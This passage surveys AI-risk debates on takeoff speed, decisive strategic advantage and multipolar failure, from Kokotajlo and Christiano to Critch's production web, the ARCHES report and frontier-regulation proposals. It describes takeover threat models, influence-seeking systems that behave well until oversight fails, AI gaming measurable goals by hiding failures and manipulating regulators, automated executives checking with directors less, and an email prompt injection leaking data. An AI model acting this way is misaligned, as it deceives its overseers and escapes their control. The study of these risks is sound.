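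Another commenter estimated that if AI research were causing such fast growth, at least a tenth of the world's output would probably be going into it. Even Google couldn't pay for a competitive project on that scale without earning some of the money back. Kokotajlo found this persuasive. In such an economy, an investor who could afford the leading project one year might be poor by comparison a year later.

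The exchange covered two ways for a project to keep its secrets without running out of money. A company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Or a government can tax the whole growing economy to fund a project that sells nothing. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Christiano did not claim that continuous progress ruled out a winner, so by then he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about who could win.

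Christiano expected a coalition against the leader to look much like the ordinary world economy, but Kokotajlo thought that a group so large could not keep its research from the leader, and that a smaller one would have to concentrate power in a few hands. He noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always gang up on the first, but usually don't. He expected two or three alliances of nearly equal strength, a multipolar outcome, though with far fewer independent powers than today.

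### Leads in ideas and leads in years

While writing a promised better version of the post, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument, which he explained in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The improved argument has three main steps. First, in a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is probably decisive. Second, leads of that length are reasonably common today. Third, there is a reasonable chance that a project could keep such a lead for the few years that matter. Kokotajlo still believed the first two steps, but the third was wrong. Commenters had often criticised it, though he thought none of them had found the real error.

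Kokotajlo had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in calendar time. Suppose that the second-placed project gains ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. Suppose also that a decisive lead is 30 years, or 300 ideas. If public discoveries then make everyone's progress ten times faster, a decisive lead is still 300 ideas, which the follower can now gain in only three years, as Kokotajlo had said. But the follower now gains 100 ideas a year and can make up the leader's 30 in less than four months, so the leader is still only a tenth of the way to a decisive lead.

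Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same happens with the projects if each relies on its own secret research. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas are public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

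The next table applies this to a project that starts six months ahead and shows how much progress at today's pace that lead would equal. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Pace of progress | Followers stay six months behind | Followers' copying speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| today's | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 times faster | 5 years | 6 months (they are about 18 days behind) |
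| 100 times faster | 50 years | 6 months (they are about 2 days behind) |

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo described a leader whose advantage narrows to six months midway through takeoff, and said this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers for the speed of progress give 5 to 50 years. By his standard, a lead equivalent to 30 years would be decisive, so a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution and followers stayed six months behind.

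### The view he ended on

Kokotajlo wrote in the review that his original argument was wrong. He told a commenter that the corrected reasoning led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He still thought that a soft takeoff *can* lead to one winner, as the title of his 2019 post claimed, but he had lost his main reason for thinking it likely.

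He described two ways a single winner could still emerge. Takeoff could last several years and still be uneven. If one corporation were doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when takeoff began, he thought that would probably be enough for it to win. A corporation might also take over the American government without fighting, through lobbying and activism that AI made more effective. He usually imagined that AI systems the corporation had built or bought would already have taken over the corporation itself.

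Kokotajlo also predicted that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which might not speed up as much as AI research. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

One commenter asked whether the power to take over should depend on a lead measured in ideas rather than years. Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" and hoped someone could find data showing that the lead a conqueror needs has shortened as the world has produced ideas faster. Without such data, both the original argument and the corrected one depend on his figure of 30 years, which he reached by thinking about military history, though he admitted he was no historian.

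### Jumps, speed and calendar time

In 2020, other writers on the forum where Kokotajlo had posted began to separate questions that people had been asking together. One writer distinguished between whether progress jumps above its earlier trend, how steep the trend is, and how long the whole process takes in calendar time. The writer then asked whether a single company or government was likely to become unstoppable. If progress jumped at AGI or just before it, the answer was presumably yes. If progress was continuous but over quickly, it was maybe, since a company or government can keep a secret for at least a few months. If progress was continuous and took long enough, it was probably no, because others would have AI nearly as powerful as the leader's.

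Progress is equally continuous in the second and third cases, but they differ in how long the process takes compared with how long people can keep a secret. This is close to Bostrom's comparison of takeoff speed with the gap between rivals.

Another contributor argued that the two camps disagreed less than it seemed. Both expected very rapid progress once AI reached human level, and they differed mainly over how much would change before then. The contributor thought a sudden takeoff would more or less guarantee a singleton, while continuous progress could produce one only if something specific, such as a very large research programme, put one developer ahead of the rest. Anyone who predicts a singleton under continuous progress therefore has to explain what would create that lead, and a national programme with unlimited funding is not a far-fetched explanation.

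### Why world output can mislead

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, also objected to Christiano's test, which defines a slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Kokotajlo cared more about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thought that point could easily come before economic growth picked up, but could also come at the same time or years later, so output was a poor guide to it.

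He reasoned that AI would cause both economic growth and loss of control, but that the two might need different abilities and different amounts of time. To accelerate the world economy, companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. They also need AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would replace few workers, but it could be worth the price to a political faction that wanted to take power.

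A small group might not even need to take power. Kokotajlo imagined a company or government project that dismissed the dangers of AI and used its newest systems to win the debate over those dangers. Persuading officials to ignore the few people calling for more safeguards would be much easier than transforming the economy. Superpowers in a cold war might also keep their best AI to themselves, so the technology to speed up growth would exist but nobody could buy it.

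Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth really picked up only around 1850. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution but faster, something like those conquests could come before growth accelerates. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy. It also gives little support to the idea of a single winner because, as he noted, the European empires fought each other while conquering other people.

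He proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that it met five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller failures give warning of larger ones
- the important AI systems differ from each other
- many people are worried about the risk
- many projects share in AI progress
- new technology has already made the world strange

Only the fourth condition concerns the number of developers, and Kokotajlo wondered whether the world might meet some conditions but not others. He called the fourth "multipolar" and contrasted it with progress "concentrated in a few projects". By that standard, a world with four or five leading AI companies would count as concentrated, yet most recent governance proposals are written for such a world.

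In one scenario, a government works with a leading technology company, requisitions all the major computing centres in the country, and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon persuades the authorities that it is safe, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though a single project controls the decisive system. In the opposite scenario, many developers have capable AI for years, but new technology takes so long to come into wide use that growth stays at 3% a year and then jumps straight to 300%, which counts as a fast takeoff by the same test.

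By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, and companies could use them in the months or years before much better versions arrived. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review defended output as an upper limit on the advantage needed to take over, since an AI that controlled more than half the world's economy could probably do so by brute force. This limit helps in judging one actor's power, but applying it requires figures for each actor's share of output. Christiano's test uses only the world total, which would be the same whether one company or a thousand had produced the growth.

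### How quickly followers can copy

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2025, returned to the question of copying. It mainly argues that a leading country's advantage can grow even if another country follows the same accelerating path. Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's. If both grow at 3% a year, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. If they stay 14 years apart as growth accelerates, and output comes to double every two years, the leader will eventually be seven doublings ahead, with an economy 128 times as large.

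The post's author thought the most serious objection to this argument was that other countries could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI had made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and engineers can take apart a robot to copy it. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI that can do mental work is most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are in other countries. The author concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

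In the comments, Kokotajlo repeated his view that leaking, spying and copying happen at a human pace, even if one country is inventing things a hundred times faster than before. The author asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, when those copying an invention start with extra clues. Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers doing the copying, while the author assumed that other countries would have superhuman AI of their own. Kokotajlo agreed that in that case copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

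They then considered a case in between, with China six months behind the United States and European companies using AI from both. Kokotajlo drew on AI 2027, a forecast he had co-written, in which research with the leader's AI runs roughly a hundred times as fast as research with AI from six months earlier. Reverse engineering with the older AI would then be far too slow, and anything followers did copy would probably be obsolete. The author accepted that this was plausible, but expected followers to get nearly equal AI once the burst of software progress ended. They could still catch up if building the robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half the world's economy by then. He argued that even a country as small as Israel might win with a six-month lead. He conceded that the United States, with over ten times as much computing power, would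 probably close such a gap quickly, so he supposed that it still needed six more months to build superintelligent AI. He called this unlikely, but thought that Israel would then have large numbers of advanced robots and weapons while American factories were still converting to build their first robots.

In all these cases, progress could be continuous. A follower's chances depend on how good its own AI is, what the leader is willing to sell, and how much computing power each has. Continuity makes a single winner less likely if weaker systems held by others can help rivals copy the leader, and if the leader loses more than it gains by keeping secrets. These assumptions are reasonable for companies that compete for customers, but weaker for a government that can tax an entire economy and ban exports.

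Coalitions do not guarantee balance either. According to calculations in the Forethought post, a country can outgrow the others by refusing to trade only if it has more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest can trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half, so a coalition could itself be the winner. Gradual progress would give such a group more time to see what was at stake and cut off its rivals, though the rivals would also have more time to catch up.

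## Research on how many competing AI systems could fail

Kokotajlo and his critics argued about whether gradual progress could still leave one project in control. From 2019, other researchers asked what could go wrong if no single project gained control and many AI systems worked for many different people. They expected several actors for various reasons, and takeoff speed mattered to fewer of these researchers than one might expect.

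### Losing control without a takeover

In March 2019, a year after his essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which describes two paths to an AI catastrophe. He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, was probably wrong. Both of his paths assume that people fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

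The first path begins with the difference between goals people can measure and goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, but there is no such test for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps far more with measurable goals. A police force with advanced AI might reduce reported crime, but eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies would raise their profits, but much of the increase would eventually come from manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

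For a while, people would notice and fix some of these problems. As society grew more complicated, the fixes would also need trial and error, and so would need measurable targets of their own. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

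The second path is more violent. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. Giving more power to systems that seem honest only rewards them for seeming honest, whether or not they are. Such systems could be useful and apparently harmless for years, until a war or a serious cyberattack caused some automated systems to fail and their failures spread to others. Once society could no longer recover, the influence-seekers would have no reason to keep behaving well. Christiano didn't know how common they would be, but thought it very plausible that ordinary training would produce some.

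Here Christiano did connect the number of systems to takeoff speed. He was imagining "reasonably broad deployment of AI", which he thought was less likely with a faster takeoff. If takeoff was fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one laboratory, and his expectations would shift back towards the picture he had rejected.

Even if AI were deployed widely, one company could supply the software for every police force and investment firm in Christiano's story. Either path to failure could occur with only one developer, although rivalry between countries makes the first path harder to leave.

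### Many people and many systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published by Andrew Critch and David Krueger in June 2020, examined 29 areas of technical research that might help prevent human extinction. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. They described the use of AI as delegation and classified it by how many people or institutions delegate and how many AI systems do the work. In *single/single* delegation, one person or institution relies on one system, while in *multi/multi* delegation, many people or institutions rely on many systems.

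Most research on catastrophic risks had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger thought that this case was unlikely to last, and gave four reasons. Suppose that a laboratory builds a very powerful system and can control it:

- Outsiders will want to own it or share control of it.
- The laboratory's own staff may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed.
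- The laboratory can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups will see what it can do and try to reproduce it.

They called their conclusion the *multiplicity thesis*. It holds that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will probably have incentives to share control of it or replicate it. The argument relies on ordinary commercial and political motives and starts with a single developer in the lead. It does not depend on a slow takeoff or on Drexler's services.

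Only the last of the four reasons leads to several developers. If outsiders win a share of control, many parties will govern one system, and if the laboratory sells copies, many customers will depend on one supplier. An incentive to copy the leader doesn't guarantee that anyone will succeed before takeoff ends, which was Bostrom's point about speed and lag.

Critch and Krueger then asked whether researchers needed to prepare for multi/multi delegation in advance. An optimist could point to the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damaged the ozone layer. A pessimist could point to the sudden stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which the trading programs of competing investors helped to cause. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle which example was the better guide, but argued that it was wise to study the problem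 before the world became unstable enough that people needed the answer. Like Dafoe's case for a broad portfolio, their argument requires only that a future with many actors be plausible.

They also described how people could lose control to a collection of systems that nobody had built as a whole. They called an AI technology *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop it. In one example, Group A runs an AI system that manages an online machine-learning platform. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks one crucial ability. Group B then releases an open-source algorithm, which A's system finds and uses to gain that ability. Neither group alone is responsible for the result, and nobody has checked whether the combination is safe.

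### Conflict and cooperation between AI systems

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk set out research on technical and political ways to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems. He drew on game theory, international relations and several other fields.

One problem he took from the study of war is that a rising power may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Today they are equally strong, so each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Next year, better AI will give the second country an 80% chance of winning. It could then expect 70 from a war, so it would reject any peaceful deal that left the first country with more than 30. The first country therefore does better by attacking now, when it can expect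 40, than by waiting.

Both countries would rather have a permanent agreement that gave the first 45 and the second 55 than fight. But once the second country is stronger, nothing makes it keep its word. The war happens even though both sides know all the facts and could divide what they are fighting over. If AI makes the balance of power change faster, this problem could become more common.

Clifton's aim makes sense only if there are at least two powerful systems, but when he stated it, he didn't predict how many there would be. Someone could think a single winner was more likely and still support the research, because a war between powerful systems might be bad enough to deserve attention.

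Dafoe and several researchers at DeepMind took a broader approach that December in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They proposed a field of AI research on problems of cooperation, in which agents look for ways to make themselves jointly better off. Researchers would build machines that can cooperate and tools that help groups of people or machines cooperate, and would study four abilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and creating institutions. The rising country in the example above lacks the ability to make commitments.

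The abstract of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* doesn't argue that AI development will have many leaders, and the paper's proposal doesn't depend on this. According to GovAI's summary, people already face cooperation problems when they drive on a highway, schedule a meeting or try to keep the peace. Two copies of one company's model would face them too if one bargained for a buyer and the other for a seller. The work soon inspired an organisation for the field, the Cooperative AI Foundation.

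### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, Critch described several ways humanity might die out without any single person or machine being the cause. He used *robust agent-agnostic process* to mean a process that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times and someone may wander off, but that person will soon rejoin and the group will still get there.

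In his main example, the process is competition between companies:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to make management software, and managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Companies that adopt the software do better than those that don't, so the rest have to follow. Some replace even their chief executives.
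3. The most automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively than others. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other and with highly automated factories. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One company in the web creates a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies. The workers receive generous retirement packages.
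5. Human-run banks are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Governments lose the records that they would need for an audit.
6. Company directors can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawsuits fail because goods are cheap and plentiful, and competition law looks mainly for harm to consumers.
7. People finally realise that the companies are pursuing production at the expense of human survival. By then everyone depends on the factories, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

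Critch then changed the details to show that they made little difference. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business until stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough, because others would take its place. Critch therefore wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce competitive pressure as well as ways to make each system safer.

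He also described scenarios that unfold quickly. In one, trading programs that belong to no conventional company make deals with almost every major firm within 150 days, and in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. In another, two countries use AI to detect attacks and threaten total retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

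Critch asked readers not to focus on takeoff speed, since he thought these processes could arise at any speed. He thought it particularly plausible that they would involve several independent actors, and that self-copying factories were more likely when companies compete, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. He therefore expected many actors because of how markets and rival states behave. His list of similar earlier work includes the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and the idea of structural risk, but not Christiano's takeoff essay or Drexler's report.

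One reader who reviewed the post thought Drexler had already reached its main insight, that AI could be disastrous even if no agent took over the world, but called the CAIS report "completely unreadable" and said nobody had cared. This was an exaggeration, since Dafoe had used the report, but it is some evidence that this audience did not come to think about many AI systems through CAIS.

The same reviewer doubted Critch's assumption that companies always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can survive for a long time without it, and customers may object to being served by machines. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped Critch develop the idea, said it directed attention to market structure: whether there are monopolies, what regulators do, and whether workers have unions. The most important competition in the story is between the companies that use the software, so a single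 developer that sold it to all of them would set off much the same process.

### Would aligned systems avoid the disaster?

Christiano disputed the story in the comments, asking why the shareholders ended up with nothing. He argued that a company whose AI did what its owners wanted could automate and invest as aggressively as any other, then spend the proceeds on its owners. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies did to build factories. He concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that their interaction did not cause the failure.

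Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and described an automated chief executive that at first regularly checks its plans with the company's directors. This slows it down, so the directors tell it to check less often, even if it warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well. Other companies do the same. All the directors wish that everyone would stop, but they have no way to make a deal. Critch warned against treating a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1.

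Christiano's central examples of misalignment include systems that keep their owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what those owners really want. To that extent, he and Critch were describing the same failure in different words, but they disagreed about how much companies would have to sacrifice to prevent it.

Christiano thought that looking after people would cost so little that competition could hardly force anyone to stop. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average, while he saves only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, his share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his point.

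Critch expected a larger advantage for groups that ignored human values early in a takeoff. He suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate so well that they overwhelmed the rest. Christiano asked why the American and Chinese makers of a product would cooperate, since a company that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch said that companies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but he left a fuller answer for a later post.

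Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the racing model, also objected that the governments able to force companies to slow down were few enough to reach an agreement. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power.

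Shulman's answer depends on power being concentrated. He accepted that the situation could change if AI let tiny companies and countries match the superpowers before the leading powers could prevent it. In that case, more developers would make a deal harder to reach.

A different commenter offered a better challenge to the idea that alignment would be enough. Suppose two governments rely on AI advisers that are aligned with them but poor at bargaining. Each adviser recommends automatic threats because it predicts that they will prevent a war, and each government trusts the advice because the system has done well in other fields. A crisis then triggers the threats. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger. That is reasonable for a superhuman system, but a government under pressure might delegate to a weaker one.

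Critch and Christiano both wanted research to continue on alignment and on how companies and countries might bargain. Critch said the underlying problem was a failure to cooperate *on* alignment, and Christiano broadly agreed. But Critch thought technology companies already had good reasons to make AI do what they wanted, so a new researcher could do more good by studying bargaining. Christiano thought better alignment was the easiest way to reduce what companies would have to give up. Another reader suggested that the dispute might depend on how hard it is to check a system's alignment. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, rules requiring regular checks could keep many competitors safe. If checking takes nearly as much work as training the system, few companies will keep it up under competition.

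### What AI risk researchers expected in 2020

The attention the new scenarios attracted doesn't by itself show how many researchers believed them. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported a survey sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. Most worked at leading organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) responded.

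The researchers were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to estimate the probability of each of these explanations:

- "Superintelligence": one hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- The second path in *What failure looks like*: several AI systems learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically.
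- The first path in *What failure looks like*: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- War: AI helps to cause or worsen a disastrous war between people.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.
- Some other scenario.

The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The single-superintelligence scenario received about as much probability as each named alternative, and the middle half of the estimates for it ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario was given a probability of 70% or more by at least one of them. On a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain), the median respondent chose 2.

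The median respondent gave 50% to the three scenarios combined in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. That is more than the sum of the three separate medians, which is possible because medians don't have to add up the way one person's estimates do. These researchers were still very worried about the risk from misaligned AI, but they were no longer thinking mainly of a single AI system.

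This is good evidence that the best-known story from Bostrom's book was not the default view among these researchers by 2020. Also, 69% said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that some may have come to expect another catastrophe first, without changing their minds about fast takeoff. The answers also relied on people's memories of their earlier views.

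The survey doesn't show that the default assumption had shifted to many comparable developers. None of the questions was about how many companies would lead AI development, and every scenario on the list could happen with only one leading company.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed only researchers who already worked on AI safety or governance, so their results don't show what AI researchers in general, or governments, believed. Scott Alexander noted in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that earlier surveys of AI experts may have missed people who thought the whole subject was silly and didn't reply.

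### From scenarios to deployed agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues brought together much of the work on conflict and cooperation. They distinguished three kinds of failure. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They expected there to be many agents because companies were about to deploy them in large numbers.

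Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, developed the other line of thought in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. A government that raises its revenue from automated companies and defends itself with machines has less need to keep its citizens satisfied. People could therefore lose influence through a series of small changes, even if no AI system tried to take power. This partly answers Christiano's question about the shareholders, whose property rights have value only while a government is willing to enforce them.

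By August 2026, government officials were working on similar problems. In *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources started from the observation that organisations were rapidly deploying AI agents. It considered failures in how agents interact separately from failures in how people govern them. Because such agents are already in use, officials can justify studying them without a theory of takeoff.

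## The turn to rules for every leading developer

Governance researchers proposed measures for several AI developers well before most governments regulated any of them. In 2019 they mostly hoped companies would cooperate voluntarily, but by 2023 they were discussing licences and fines. Few of their reasons for covering several companies at once depended on a forecast about takeoff.

### Asking companies to cooperate

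In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, described AI safety as a problem that competing companies would have to solve together. They argued that customers, courts and regulators push most industries to make safe products, but that this pressure is weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A company that spends longer on testing may lose to one that doesn't, so all may cut their testing even if each would prefer that everyone was careful.

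Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set this out as a game between two companies, each of which can be careful or cut corners. Suppose that one company values the four possible results like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 2 |

The company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 2, although both would have got 6 by being careful. If fines and lost customers reduce the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival from 8 to 5, the company should be careful when it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too. Sharing safety research would also improve the outcome for a company that is careful when its rival is not. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the necessary chance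 falls to one half.

Cooperation therefore depends on how much the companies trust each other and on the value of each of the four results. Askell and colleagues suggested correcting false beliefs about AI development, doing safety research together, opening more of the work to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. None of these measures would be legally binding, though they thought self-regulation might need government backing. American nuclear plants inspect each other through an industry body that has an agreement with the national regulator. The chemical industry's equivalent had no such agreement, and observers generally consider it less successful.

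They discussed takeoff, citing Christiano's 2018 essay and the AI Impacts page among the arguments against sudden jumps, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who had discussed the possibility of one. They did not take a side. If progress did jump, they wrote, one company's system might be years ahead of the next best, and customers and courts would react too late. Safety measures that apply before release would then matter more. They added that a company might gain a decisive advantage even without a jump, if progress was fast enough.

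They also considered a race without a finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. Their analysis applies to such a race as long as several companies are competing and no leader is yet secure. They noted that, according to earlier economic research, such races tend to end with one firm in a lasting monopoly. Their argument depends on there being several comparable developers, and they explicitly declined to make predictions.

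One of their examples would even reduce the number of developers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. If every laboratory made and kept that promise, a close race would end with one project.

Cooperation is easier if companies can check each other's promises. Brundage and other colleagues addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which covers how organisations can support claims that an AI system is safe, secure, fair or respectful of privacy, and how outsiders can assess those claims. It applies to any AI developer, leading or not. Such checks would be at least as useful if there were only one leading developer, because the public would have no competing product to compare with that developer's.

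### Three problems for regulators

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft discussed what compulsory rules might look like. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. They did not think existing models had reached that point, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. They based their case for regulation on three problems.

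The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's overall error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly, as when language models became able to unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Users also find new abilities after release, for example by telling a model to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine.

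Critics had called these jumps an illusion created by how researchers score the test. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. As a model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 80% to 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the task jumps from 11% to 35% to 90%. Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict it.

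The *deployment safety problem* is that developers can't reliably prevent harm once people are using a model. For example, someone could hide an instruction in an email that makes an AI assistant send out its owner's private data. The same skill can also be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it, since a model that writes good advertisements can also write good propaganda.

The *proliferation problem* is that abilities spread quickly. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues gave five examples, which they said were not necessarily typical:

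| Original | What followed | Delay | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia) | invented faces on fake social media accounts | immediate | Nvidia published the model |
| LLaMA (Meta) | copies on public websites | about 1 week | users leaked it |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | about 3 months | researchers trained a model on answers from an OpenAI system |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | about 7 months | a competitor built its own model |
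| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold | about 2 years | other researchers reproduced it |

The problems of unexpected capabilities and deployment safety would exist even if there were only one developer. So would some kinds of proliferation, because people can steal a model or download a published one without having a laboratory. In the table, only Gopher and OpenFold clearly show another organisation building something as good as the original. Later research found that the method behind Alpaca did not reproduce the abilities of the larger model that Alpaca imitated.

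The argument about proliferation therefore assumes that a few organisations can build frontier models and many people could use them. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, which requires several capable developers. But their argument also relied on there not being too many. If millions of people, rather than a "handful", could build such models, they thought governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to strengthen defences against it.

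The Gopher example also shows how hard it is to measure a lead from outside. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021. An observer might have put OpenAI 19 months ahead, but DeepMind had developed Gopher by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's announcement. A gap of that length would matter more in a rapid takeoff than it did in 2020.

### From standards to licences

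Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments begin by helping experts, companies and the public to agree on safety standards. Regulators would also need to see what developers were doing, through compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Finally, governments would need a way to make companies comply. Anderljung and colleagues expected the mildest option, voluntary certification, to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could instead impose fines, or governments could require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

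A licence to release a model resembles the approval a drug needs before a company can sell it. Licences for development are rarer, but the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and makes most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins register with the government. The case for licensing development is that someone could steal a model before its release, or a company could use it internally and never release it.

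The standards would require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and keep monitoring it after release. The results would determine what a developer could do with the model. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. If an assistant could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture, the developer should keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

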